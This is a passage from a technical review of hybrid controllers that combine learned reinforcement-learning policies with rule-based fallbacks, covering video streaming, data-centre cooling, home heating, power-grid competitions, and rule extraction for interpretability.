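Loki learned online in a commercial video system over 101 million sessions. It lowered the 95th-percentile stall rate by 26.30% to 44.24% compared with other controllers, so a rate of 4%, for example, would fall to between 2.2% and 2.9%. It also raised 95th-percentile throughput by 1.76% to 2.17%. These tail improvements support the researchers' aim more directly than a better average would. About five million sessions lie beyond the 95th percentile, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

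Zhu, Su and colleagues (2024) later reported, in *Improving the application performance of Loki via algorithm optimization*, that Loki's decisions often swing between the two ends of the permitted range, so the bitrate fails to follow the network. This oscillation occurs without switching between controllers. Part of the cause may be that Loki combines the features by multiplying them one by one. If the rule's network and the learned one both score a high bitrate at 0.8 and a low one at 0.2, the products are 0.64 and 0.04, so a preference of four to one becomes sixteen to one. If both lean slightly the other way a moment later, the fused decision can jump to the opposite end.

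In Loki+, Zhu and colleagues replaced the multiplication with a simpler fusion of trends and also changed the reward and the training objective. In simulation, Loki+ cut the stall rate by 20% to 60% compared with Loki, at a similar bitrate. Because they changed several things at once, the multiplication is still only a possible cause. Loki-plus, a separate system, fuses the rule's network with a learner that retains more of its past experience. *Toward Optimal Live Video Streaming QoE* (2024) reports that Loki-plus improved both average and tail performance on a live video service.

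Xiao and colleagues compared their controller, Fiammetta, with GCC, OnRL and Loki on a testbed that replayed network conditions from WeChat for Business. Over 389 hours of video, Fiammetta had 3.6% to 16.2% higher bitrates and 6.3% to 21.9% less stalling than the other three. It trains in advance to adapt quickly, and updates itself within seconds when the network changes, without handing control to a rule. It starts adapting when conditions have moved halfway out of the range it last adapted to, so it relies on a trigger, as a fallback does. The comparison suggests that fast learning can replace some of what a fallback provides, although researchers usually tune their own system more carefully than its rivals.

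### A randomized trial in video streaming

*Learning in situ* (2020) is the most careful study of how far to trust a gain of 14% in a field test. Yan, Ayers and colleagues built Puffer, a free website that streams live television, and randomly assigned each session to one of several algorithms for choosing video quality. Viewers did not know which algorithm they had. Over about a year, 63,508 users watched 38.6 years of video. The main experiment compared five algorithms on 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of viewing.

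| Algorithm | Who chooses the quality | Time stalled | Picture quality | Variation in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based rule | rule | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| MPC | rule that plans ahead | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |
| RobustMPC | rule that plans cautiously | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |
| Pensieve | learned policy | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| Fugu | planning rule with a learned forecast | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |

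Pensieve, whose failures on unfamiliar networks motivated the triggers of Rotman and colleagues, stalled slightly less than the simple buffer-based rule but had worse picture quality. The difference in stalls may be due to chance, because even with at least two and a half years of video for each algorithm, the margin of error on time stalled was between ±13% and ±21%. Only 4% of streams had any stalls, and slow connections accounted for 83% of stalls but only 14% of viewing time.

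Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of video to reliably distinguish two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%. OnRL's test had 543 hours, or about 23 days. The comparison is not exact, because stalls were more than ten times as common on Taobao Live, and running both controllers in the same session removes some of the differences between users. Even so, the 14.22% figure is better read as an encouraging sign than as a measurement.

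*Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports a week-long test at Facebook in which a learned policy similar to Pensieve outperformed the company's hand-made algorithms across more than 30 million sessions. Yan and colleagues point out that any change in the share of time stalled was within statistical noise.

The trial had some weaknesses as a test of Pensieve. The other four algorithms received a measure of picture quality for each chunk, whereas Pensieve optimized the bitrate. Puffer also ran on a single university server. To address the objection that Pensieve had trained on the wrong networks, Yan and colleagues retrained it on speeds recorded from Puffer's users. In a month-long comparison, it improved but remained significantly worse than the buffer-based rule.

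Fugu, also a hybrid, did best overall. A learned network predicts the probabilities of different arrival times for a chunk of a given size, and a conventional planner uses them to choose the next five chunks. Suppose the player has three seconds of video left, and a high-quality chunk has a 90% chance of arriving in two seconds and a 10% chance of taking eight. A planner using only the most likely time would predict no stall. Fugu's planner calculates an expected stall of 0.1 × (8 − 3) = 0.5 seconds. Stalling loses 100 points per second, so this would lose 50, while the chunk's picture quality adds about 17. The planner therefore picks a smaller chunk. When Yan and colleagues replaced the probabilities with a single best guess, viewers spent five times as much time waiting.

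A forecast, unlike a decision, can also be checked within seconds, so Fugu can learn from recorded downloads without trying out bad choices on viewers. Training on real data was essential, as a version trained in an emulator did far worse on real networks than every other algorithm. But daily retraining brought no measurable benefit, and versions up to 11 months old did equally well.

The trial doesn't refute OnRL or Loki, because the buffer-based rule can't run a video call, which has hardly any buffer. But few tests of hybrids meet the trial's standard of evidence.

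### Learning from the rule's records

OnRL's fallback is meant to make learning on live calls acceptable. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in a laboratory network by training their own online learner from scratch with OnRL's fallback. During training, 62% of calls had a lower bitrate than with GCC and 43% had more freezing, with increases of up to 79%. They explain that the fallback acts only once problems are severe, so it can't prevent the many smaller mistakes, such as jumps in bitrate or long periods of unused bandwidth. Starting from scratch is harsher than OnRL's practice of starting new users with the averaged network, but that network first has to be trained on some users' calls.

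Mowgli avoids the problem by learning only from records of calls that GCC controlled. This works because GCC usually adjusts the bitrate in the right direction, but too late. After a drop in bandwidth, the records contain both the high bitrates that caused congestion and the lower ones that ended it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a controller with perfect knowledge of the network could raise bitrates by 19% on average and reduce freezing by 80% using only the bitrates that GCC had chosen in the same call, in a better order.

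A learner without perfect knowledge has to guess what would have happened if GCC had acted earlier. Errors in these guesses are dangerous because training favours actions whose value is overestimated. Mowgli therefore lowers the estimated value of actions unlike those in the records and raises the value of recorded ones. Where there is little data, it learns to copy GCC. The rule thus acts as a fallback during training, and the finished controller doesn't need to switch. Without these adjustments, the 90th-percentile freeze rate was more than 11 times as high.

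In emulated calls, Mowgli's bitrates were 15% to 39% higher than GCC's, depending on the percentile, and came close to those of the online learner. Agarwal and colleagues then alternated Mowgli and GCC on real mobile networks in four US cities, two of which had supplied no training data. Mowgli's bitrates were higher than GCC's in both pairs of cities. Freezing did not differ significantly between the controllers in 120 runs per controller for each pair, but they note that freezes are too rare for a test of this size to detect a difference reliably.

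Copying the rule where data is thin does not protect Mowgli on unfamiliar networks. On wired and 3G networks, a version trained on 4G and 5G records had a median bitrate 45.8% lower than a version trained on those networks, and its 75th-percentile freeze rate was 40 times as high. Mowgli monitors its records for such changes and retrains, but it has no rule to take over in the meantime.

Microsoft has since deployed a controller of this kind in Teams. Khairy, Mittag and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation*, trained it on about a million calls that a rule-based estimator had controlled. Its reward comes from models that predict how people would rate the sound and picture. In a live A/B test, which ran the new controller and the rule-based baseline on separate groups of calls, the share of calls that users rated as poor was 11.41% lower with the new controller. This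 is the strongest field result for any of the call controllers here. Khairy and colleagues describe OnRL as feasible in a narrow setting but consider continued exploration across a business service too risky.

### A fallback that measures its own uncertainty

A controller that learned only from records can still meet a situation that the records don't cover. Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Bandwidth Estimation for Real-Time Communication with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a fallback for this case. Their system, RBWE, learned from a public collection of Teams calls. It contains ten networks that each estimate how good a proposed bitrate would be. From the ten estimates it computes

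U = (standard deviation) / (average)

and if U is above 0.4, it discards the learned bitrate. If the average is 50 and the standard deviation 10, U is 0.2 and the learned bitrate goes ahead. With a standard deviation of 25, U is 0.5 and GCC decides. GCC calculates its own bitrate throughout the call, so a replacement is always ready.

RBWE's trigger resembles the value disagreement that worked well for Rotman and colleagues, and improves on it in one way. Their trigger depended only on the situation, whereas RBWE's also depends on the proposed action, so a strange bitrate on a familiar network can set it off. But Rotman and colleagues waited for several alarms in a row before switching, while RBWE chooses again every 60 milliseconds, and Kai and colleagues describe no minimum time for either controller. If U hovers around 0.4, the bitrate could jump repeatedly between two different estimates.

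RBWE has not had a field test. In about 400 emulated calls, its average quality score was 67.6, against 65.9 for GCC, its fallback. The tenth percentile was 60.0, against 50.6 for GCC, and a fallback ought to help in the worst calls. But RBWE scored lower than GCC (52.8 against 53.7) on the half of the score that covers delay, loss and bandwidth, so the whole gain came from sharper video. The formula for that half also fits HRCC's scores, and RBWE would have scored below GCC if it were the only measure.

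Kai and colleagues do not report how often GCC took over or how the system performed without it. The better tenth percentile could therefore come from the uncertainty check, the learned policy, or a further safeguard that lowers the proposed bitrate when the policy's output is spread out.

### Separating the fallback from the learner

Most of these systems were tested against GCC, which may be a weak baseline. In *Tight Loops, Smooth Streams* (Karimi, Fouladi and colleagues, 2026), a controller without learning reached 1.5 times GCC's bitrate on recorded mobile networks and cut the 95th-percentile delay by 57%. Song and Meo, in *Debunking Reinforcement Learning for Bandwidth Estimation in Real-Time Communications*, argue that a simple regression model that predicts bandwidth directly is enough. If a better rule can match the hybrids, some of their gains came from GCC's slowness, and that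 rule would also be a better fallback.

Field tests can reveal rare failures that laboratory tests miss because nobody thought to simulate them, but they need to be large. If a controller fails badly once in 1,000 hours, there is a 58% chance that no failure will occur in a 543-hour test. Each algorithm in the Puffer trial ran for about 23,000 hours on average, long enough to expect around 23 such failures.

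A large test of a hybrid against a rule measures the combined effect of the learned policy and its fallback. To isolate the fallback's effect, an operator would have to run the learned policy alone on some users, exposing them to the failures the fallback is meant to prevent. Taobao Live's refusal to test single modules on its users is therefore understandable, and other operators are probably reluctant too. Stall rates from OnRL's one-hour laboratory test suggest that the fallback has a large effect, but the test was a single run on a replayed network.

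A simpler experiment would randomize the takeovers. Whenever the trigger fires, the system could randomly hand control to the rule or leave the policy in charge, then compare the next few seconds of the call. At the 17 takeovers an hour OnRL had in the laboratory, a month like the one on Taobao Live would produce about 9,000 such comparisons. An emergency limit could end the worst cases early, and the operator could withhold the rule at one alarm in ten instead of one in two. The experiment would measure the fallback's immediate effect in real conditions and show how many takeovers were unnecessary. It would not measure what the policy learns from the penalty for switching, which would require training separate policies with and without it.

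## Site trials and competitions in cooling, buildings and power grids

Engineers ran cooling plants and power grids on hand-written rules long before anyone tried learned controllers there, so those rules are both the standard a learned controller has to beat and the fallback if it fails. Keeping them as a fallback costs almost nothing, because the plant already has them and the staff know how they behave. But the rules also contain undocumented knowledge, which causes trouble when a learned controller replaces them.

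### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data centre staff, who carried them out by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system drops combinations that break a safety constraint or whose effect it can't predict with confidence, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The local control system checks this choice against its own constraints before carrying it out.

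If the system violates a constraint anyway, it switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, and the on-site rules then take over smoothly to avoid sudden changes. Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, which Gamble and Gao acknowledge reduces the savings. The fallback rate would not reflect this loss, because a controller that stays well inside the limits rarely triggers a takeover.

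Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. The baseline is the same data centres before AI control, so the comparison also includes the effect of anything else that changed. The published curve is a twelve-month average, but the system had been in direct control for less than a year, so some of the figures must cover a shorter period or include months when staff still carried out the recommendations by hand.

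*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves Google's system out of its confirmed cases of reinforcement learning because it may be predictive control, in which a model forecasts the result of each setting and the controller picks the setting with the best forecast. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes its own algorithm as similar to Google's. That algorithm also forecasts energy use and picks the best action, then retrains daily on the results, so the disagreement is largely about whether to call this method reinforcement learning.

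### A trial on alternate days

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, tested their learned controller, BCOOLER, on a university campus and at a site combining a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each site had a chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the buildings' air. Rules called the Sequence of Operations decided which machines ran and what targets, or setpoints, they aimed for. BCOOLER took over twelve of these choices, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps.

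BCOOLER had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later measurements, such as the temperature of the water supply. It can always meet the first kind, because it considers only settings that satisfy them. The second kind requires a forecast. Ten neural networks predict the energy use and the constrained measurements over the next 15 minutes for up to 100,000 combinations of settings. Where a measurement has an upper limit u, a combination stays in the running only if

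μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ their standard deviation. With a limit of 45°F, a prediction of 44.2 passes if σ is 0.5 but not if it is 1.0. BCOOLER compares energy use with the same caution, so it prefers 400 kW with σ = 10 to 395 kW with σ = 20. In 5% of decisions it explores, and then uncertainty counts in an action's favour, but the limits still apply.

Unlike the video-call controller RBWE, BCOOLER responds to an uncertain action by taking the next best one, so control returns to the old rules only under these conditions:

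- No combination of settings passes all the constraints, or a software fault prevents BCOOLER from producing one.
- BCOOLER has violated a constraint by more than a tolerated amount.
- Either the researchers or Trane are uncomfortable with its recommendations and switch it off.

After AI control switches off, an operator has to turn it back on by hand. The system therefore can't switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers, but it may miss hours of savings after a false alarm. Luo and colleagues don't report how often control went back to the old rules.

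Some of these handovers came mainly from errors in the list of constraints rather than from a poor learned policy. Facility managers can easily tell whether a particular situation is acceptable, but they had never had to write down every constraint in advance. Some constraints on the first list conflicted, so at times no action was left. In other cases the list barred BCOOLER from actions that the old rules took. The researchers and Trane found such errors by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and loosened the constraints.

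The old rules' records were also poor training data. Mowgli could learn video-call control from GCC's records because GCC constantly changes its bitrate, but the Sequence of Operations often chose the same settings. Networks trained on its records therefore learned to predict energy use from the state of the plant alone. Luo and colleagues ended up training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the rules.

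### What the cooling trial measured

The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on each day of the week once every two weeks. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's decisions still affected the plant. They then sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand, and compared the controllers only over similar hours.

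An invented example shows why sorting the hours by temperature matters. Suppose the old rules use 300 kW in mild hours and 500 kW in hot ones, while the learner uses 270 kW and 475 kW, which saves 10% and 5%. If 60% of the learner's hours are mild but only 40% of the rules' hours are, the learner averages 352 kW and the rules average 420 kW, an apparent saving of 16%. Averaging the separate savings for mild and hot hours gives 7.5% if the two are equally common overall.

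BCOOLER reduced energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, and broke the measurement constraints about as often as the old rules did. The baseline was fairly strong because the engineers had tuned the rules while preparing the sites for the trial. An operator who compared the new energy bills with last year's would also have credited the learner with the savings from that tuning. Google's historical comparison could contain the same error.

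At least part of the gain is due to the learner. The old rules used a fixed temperature setting for the water leaving the cooling towers, and BCOOLER usually chose a lower one. The towers then used more power, but the chillers used less, and total consumption fell. BCOOLER also learned to correct for a badly calibrated sensor. Operators could probably have improved the towers' setting by hand, though, and the trial did not include a third controller with a better rule.

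Another part of the savings may come from a new rule inside BCOOLER. A chiller cannot be switched on and off more than once every two hours, but the networks forecast only 15 minutes ahead. The researchers therefore used old data and expert advice to write rules for how many chillers to run, and let the learner decide the rest. At one site, one chiller used less power than two when demand was about 200 tons of cooling, but more than two at 800 tons, so a better rule for this choice alone could save energy. Luo and colleagues did not run experiments that removed one part at a time. Each would have needed a long side-by-side run, because weather and equipment keep changing.

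Three months at one site also leave most of the year untested, and both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons. BCOOLER saved most when it was cool and demand was low, and less when the machines ran near full capacity, which left it few choices. A site with long, hot summers might therefore save less than 9%. The savings also grew during the trial, perhaps because the controller had more data, the researchers fixed software faults, or the autumn was cooler. The 2026 survey counts this work as two live experiments, not a lasting deployment.

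### Heating and cooling in homes

Heating and cooling rules are usually simpler in homes than in large buildings, and so easier to beat. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) compares two standard learning algorithms with a rule that has a "deadband" of 0.5°C. While people are at home, the rule turns up the heating only when a room is more than 0.5°C below the comfort range, and the cooling only when it is more than 0.5°C above. While they are out, it heats to 18°C and cools to 27°C.

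All controllers get the same measurements, limits and comfort range, but the rule reacts only after a room has become uncomfortable. If the comfort range starts at 21°C, the rule does not start heating until the room falls below 20.5°C. A learner can score better by starting earlier, or by warming the house before people return. A rule with a smaller deadband and a timer could do much of this too. The researchers tuned the learners' settings with an automatic search, and a fair test would tune the deadband the same way.

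These learners trained for 500,000 steps, which would take almost five years at the rate of BCOOLER's plants, which supplied one data point every five minutes. Such a learner therefore has to practise in a simulator, and its results in a real house depend on how well the simulator matches that house. Model predictive control, which uses a model of the building to plan ahead, is harder to beat than the deadband rule. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in homes in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*. Luo and colleagues see the cost of building and maintaining a detailed model for every building as a main argument for reinforcement learning.

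A learner can also leave the old controller in charge and only tune it. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) distinguishes this role from direct control. A PID controller sets its output from the current error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing:

output = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

The learner chooses the three constants. Standard tuning recipes need repeating whenever the building or its equipment changes, but a learner could adjust the constants continuously.

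Letting the learner only tune the controller limits some kinds of harm. Suppose the controller uses only the proportional term, Kp is 10% of full heating power per degree, and the learner may at most halve or double it. In a room that is 2°C too cold, the old setting gives 20% power and the learner can choose only between 10% and 40%, so the room still gets heat. A policy that set the power directly could switch the heating off. Tuning can still cause instability, because a high Kp can make the temperature swing above and below the target. As with the cluster scheduler whose score weights Asenov and colleagues tuned, any improvement from the learner has to be compared with what ordinary tuning would achieve.

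### Power grids that mostly need no action

Rules play an unusual role in running a transmission grid, because the best action is often to do nothing. In 2019 the French grid operator RTE launched a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), in which programs called agents control a simulated grid in five-minute steps. A line's loading is its current as a percentage of its limit. A line that stays above 100% for about 15 minutes disconnects, and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload. The run ends when some customers lose power.

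An agent can change how much each power station produces, which is expensive. It can also switch lines on and off, or split a substation so that the lines meeting there form two separate groups. These changes to the grid's layout cost almost nothing, but there are tens of thousands to choose from. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes scenarios that the organisers of the first competition included to catch agents that act needlessly. In one of them no line ever overloaded, and in others the overloads went away by themselves.

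Acting needlessly on a power grid can be worse than not acting at all. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) tested agents on a small grid with 14 substations and scenarios of 28 days. An agent that never acted survived 10.5% of the time on average, while a standard learned agent survived 1.1%.

One of the 2019 agents introduced a remedy that later entrants adopted. The agent does nothing while every line's loading is below an activation threshold, and uses the learned policy only when some line exceeds that threshold. A rule therefore decides when the learned policy may act, which is the reverse of both RL-Hybrid and Simplex. Simplex wouldn't work here because no known baseline can always rescue an overloaded grid.

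van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the threshold matters on the same small grid. They trained networks with one threshold and tested them with others. The table shows the share of the scenario that two of these agents survived.

| Threshold during the test | Network trained at 80% | Network trained at 95% |
|---|---|---|
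| 80% | 45.0% | 19.1% |
| 90% | 74.7% | 66.7% |
| 95% | 78.6% | 87.3% |
| 99% | 75.6% | 95.8% |

Each column uses the same network, so the differences within a column come from the rule alone. The network trained at 95% did badly at 80% partly because it had never been trained on a lightly loaded grid. But the network trained at 80% had been, and it also did much better when the rule called it less often. Most of the gain therefore came from how the agent divided decisions between the rule and the network. The best result, 97.1%, came from training and testing at 99%. A threshold above 100% would probably make the agent act too late.

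When an opponent in the simulation disconnected lines at random times, no agent survived more than a tenth of the scenario. The learned agents still did best with a high threshold, at 7.0%. A rule that reconnects lines as soon as possible raised the survival of one trained network from 2.4% to 4.7%.

A cluster scheduler can't use this design directly, because jobs wait until the scheduler acts, whereas power keeps flowing when a grid agent does nothing. The closest equivalent would be to let a greedy rule run the cluster and consult the learned policy only when, for example, network contention nears a limit.

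### How much the learned policy adds

Once the threshold is set, the controller still needs a way to choose a good action in an emergency. A simple rule is to simulate every permitted action and take the one that results in the lowest load on the most heavily loaded line. On the small grid without attacks, van der Sar and colleagues found that this rule survived every scenario, while their standard learned agent survived 87.3%. Under attack, the rule survived 9.0% and the agent 4.7%.

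The rule was slower than the network, taking about 370 milliseconds per decision compared with two. Zetto and colleagues count 142 actions in the corresponding set, so each simulation takes roughly 2.6 milliseconds. A larger competition grid has 66,918 substation actions. At that speed, testing them all would take almost three minutes per decision, and simulating a larger grid is slower. In the 2020 competition, an agent had 30 minutes for all 24 week-long scenarios. A learned policy can therefore help by shortening the list of actions to simulate.

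An engineer can also choose in advance which actions an agent may simulate. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) compared rule-based agents with a learned hybrid on a region of the larger grid. All the main agents leave the grid's layout alone until a line reaches 90% of capacity. The original rule, from a Huawei team's 2020 entry, then simulates 208 preselected actions. Lehna and colleagues added 300 actions that keep the grid stable even if any one important line fails, and a rule that restores the original layout when no line is above 80%. In the hybrid, a network trained by reinforcement learning ranks the same 508 actions, and the agent simulates them in that order until it finds one that is good enough.

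Each agent ran with 30 random seeds. On the competition's scale, an agent that never acts scores 0 and one that completes every scenario scores 80.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original rule | 38.4 |
| With the added actions | 41.9 |
| With the added actions and the return to the original layout | 48.9 |
| Learned hybrid with both additions | 49.1 |

The better rule raised the score by 10.5 points and the learned ranking by 0.2. Given the spread between seeds, the learned ranking's true effect on the score is probably between −2 and +2.5 points, though it did make the agent faster. The Huawei team's learned agent once beat the team's own rule by 52.4 to 44.7, but it did poorly on all 30 seeds in a newer version of the simulator, where the original rule still scored 38.4. Single results are also unreliable because scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of four to five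 points, so two equally good agents could easily differ by six points in one run each.

The 2020 results give more support to learning. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that a team from Baidu won the track that included attacks on power lines, scoring 59.3 to the runner-up's 46.9, after a new training method added about 10 points in the last days. Its agent often carried out several changes in a row, which a rule that looks one step ahead can't plan. But in the other track, where the share of renewable energy changed, an expert system without learning came second with 49.3 to the winner's 51.1. All the top-ten agents in both tracks, including the winners, simulated actions before choosing one rather than relying on a neural network alone.

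Zetto and colleagues replaced the one-step simulation with a tree search, which tries out sequences of actions. Their best agent survived 98.4% of the time on the small grid, against 91.8% for a learned agent with several helpful rules. With no learned guidance, the search reached about 90%, the same as with a hand-written estimate of each position's value, and needed less training. Guidance from a learned value function slowed the system so much that it couldn't finish training in 72 hours. They suggest that the search and the physics may contribute more to grid control than the learned policy does.

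The 2026 competition used a grid with 118 substations. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) describe their entry, a controller with no learned policy, in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*. When the controller forecasts a high load on a line, it gathers candidate actions from a library of substation layouts, a shortlist of lines to open, and an optimization that adjusts power stations and storage. It simulates each candidate ten minutes ahead and picks the best, and it can combine actions from different regions. It completed 189 of the 208 test scenarios, scored 64.4, and placed in the top five.

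Part of that score may depend on a quirk of the competition's simulated opponent, which cancels an attack if any line on its target list for that region is already out of service. The controller therefore disconnects one such line per region in advance, when the load allows it, and tries to keep it disconnected. On a real grid this would only remove capacity, because a storm can bring down a line even if another is already out.

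## Studies of whether rules make a learned controller understandable

Krame Kadurha and colleagues can explain why their grid controller disconnects healthy lines, because they deliberately programmed it to. A neural network might have learned the same behaviour by trial and error, and its operators would have seen lines go out of service for no apparent reason. Preventing such surprises is a common argument for adding rules to a learned controller. But an operator who calls a hybrid controller understandable may mean that the rule is readable, that it is clear when the rule takes over, or that the whole system behaves predictably.

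A system can have some of these properties and lack others. The load balancer's safeguard, training wheels, uses a shortest-queue rule that is easy to read, as is its trigger, a queue of 100 requests. But to predict when a queue will reach 100, an operator has to know how the neural network will distribute requests. The call controller RBWE switches to GCC when its ten neural networks disagree too much. The formula for disagreement is simple, but nobody can work out its value by watching the call.

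### What a greedy fallback explains

Here is an invented log from a GPU scheduler like RL-Hybrid. When the network picks the null action, a greedy rule starts the oldest waiting job that fits.

| Round | Free GPUs | Waiting jobs, oldest first | Network | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | A (8 GPUs), B (8) | starts B | not used |
| 2 | 8 | A (8) | null action | starts A |
| 3 | 0 | C (4) | null action | nothing fits |
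| 4 | 8 | C (4), D (8) | starts D | not used |
| 5 | 4 | C (4), E (4) | null action | starts C |

The rule explains why A started in round 2 and C in round 5, since each was the oldest job that fit. Round 3 needs no explanation. But A's owner can't learn from the log why the network chose B first in round 1, or why it declined A in round 2.

The fallback does let an operator who knows nothing about the network rely on some job starting whenever one fits. In round 2, for example, A was the only job that fit, so either the network or the rule was going to start it. With several jobs in the queue, though, the operator can't tell which one will start. To explain the network's choices, someone has to make the network readable or replace it with something that is.

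### Copying a network into a decision tree

One way to do this is to train a decision tree to imitate the network, the reverse of what Loki's designers did when they trained a network to reproduce a rule. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Practically Deploying Heavyweight Adaptive Bitrate Algorithms With Teacher-Student Learning*, present PiTree, which makes such copies of video-streaming controllers. They mainly wanted controllers light enough to run on phones. PiTree works in four steps:

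1. The network streams simulated videos, and the program records each state and the bitrate that the network chose.
2. A standard algorithm builds a tree from these records.
3. The tree streams simulated videos by itself, and the program records the states it reaches.
4. The program asks the network which bitrate it would have chosen in each of those states, adds the answers to the records and returns to step 2.

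Without the last step, the tree would learn only from states that the network reaches. Suppose the network always keeps at least ten seconds of video in the buffer. If the tree once picks too high a bitrate, it may have only three seconds left, and it has no training example for that state. Its next choice may then be wrong too, which can make things worse. Training on the network's choices in such states teaches the tree how to recover.

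The tree's training also penalizes large errors more than small ones. If r is the tree's bitrate and r* the network's, the penalty is

(r − r*)² / (highest bitrate − lowest bitrate)²

With bitrates from 0.3 to 4.3 megabits per second, choosing 2.3 when the network chose 4.3 costs 0.25, and choosing 0.3 costs 1.

A tree with 100 leaves, or possible endpoints, kept about 97% of Pensieve's score on average. Across three controllers, seven sets of network recordings and three ways of scoring, the average loss was below 3%. One controller was RobustMPC, a hand-written planning rule, and Meng and colleagues gave its tree 500 leaves. So the size of a tree depends on how complicated the controller's behaviour is, and a controller with short, readable code can still behave in complicated ways.

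Meng and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the tree's bitrates can differ from the original's, but it is loose. For a video of 48 chunks, it allows a typical error of 32% of the range between the lowest and highest bitrate, so the measured losses are better evidence of the tree's quality.

A decision tree with 100 leaves contains 99 tests, but if the tree is balanced, each decision uses only about seven of them. So an operator can easily trace why the player chose a certain bitrate. Predicting how the player will behave over a whole video is harder, and the PiTree experiments didn't test whether people could do it.

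*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) applies decision trees to Pensieve and to AuTO, a learned scheduler for network traffic, to help operators understand both systems. The trees contained well-known heuristics and strategies that were new to the researchers, who describe using the trees in design and debugging.

How far an operator can trust such a tree depends on which controller is running. If the tree replaces the network, its explanations are exact, but performance drops by a few percent. If the network stays in charge and the tree only explains it, the explanation is wrong whenever the two disagree. A score of 97% doesn't measure how often that happens, because two controllers can earn similar scores with different decisions. In a scheduler like RL-Hybrid, replacing the network with a tree would make all the decisions readable, including the null actions.

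### Fewer rules with slanted boundaries

An ordinary decision tree tests one variable at a time, so it needs many small steps to follow a boundary that depends on two variables together. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules that test weighted sums of variables instead. Each rule gives the action as a formula, which suits controllers that set a continuous quantity such as a force. After building a tree, the program merges neighbouring regions with similar formulas, and it corrects the result by querying the network on new states, as PiTree does.

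One of their tasks is Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. The extracted controller has just two rules and performs as well as the network. In one region of states, the car's acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4, and everywhere else it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is the position and v the velocity, both scaled to between 0 and 1. The first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so the two rules push the car in opposite directions. Anyone can check this by hand, which isn't possible with the network.

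On nine simulated control tasks, ORCAID's rules earned at least as much reward as those from three other extraction methods, except on a running robot, where the deficit was small and statistically insignificant. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also found that copying the network's actions more closely didn't always produce a better controller. In a double-pendulum task, tiny errors in the actions were enough to upset the balance.

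They then used the rules to look for weaknesses in the networks. Many control tasks are symmetric, so the mirror image of a good response to leaning left should also work for leaning right. Their program mirrored an extracted rule, let it override the network in the mirrored region and checked whether the reward rose. On the double pendulum, the reward rose in 38% of attempts, by up to 5%, while rules from the other three methods brought no improvement. This is evidence that readable rules can help correct a controller, although a program rather than a person made the corrections.

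Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measured readability mainly by counting the numbers and conditions in each rule set. They also asked six language models to grade the rules on 15 questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. For Mountain Car, ORCAID's rules averaged 4.3 and those of an ordinary tree averaged 2.1. The researchers left a survey of people for future work and acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that these grades match human judgement.

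### Learning rules without a network

A designer can also skip the network and search for good rules directly. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) does this with an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 200 random lists of if-then rules and plays five games with each. It then keeps the best lists and creates new ones by changing and recombining them. A list's fitness is its average score minus a penalty for each condition it contains, which favors shorter lists.

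The table compares the evolved lists with a neural network trained by a standard method, on three small control tasks. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Evolved rules | Network | Size of the rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 500.0 | 500.0 | 1 rule, 2 conditions |
| MountainCar | −88.7 | −108.2 | 5 rules, 7 conditions |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part pendulum) | −75.1 | −94.2 | 3 rules, 7 conditions |

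The network's training on MountainCar seems to have ended soon after it passed −110, the score that counts as success, so it might have improved with more training. The evolved lists may also have benefited from luck, because the program picked them from hundreds of candidates after testing each on only five games. The comparison is still good evidence that a few rules are enough for tasks this small.

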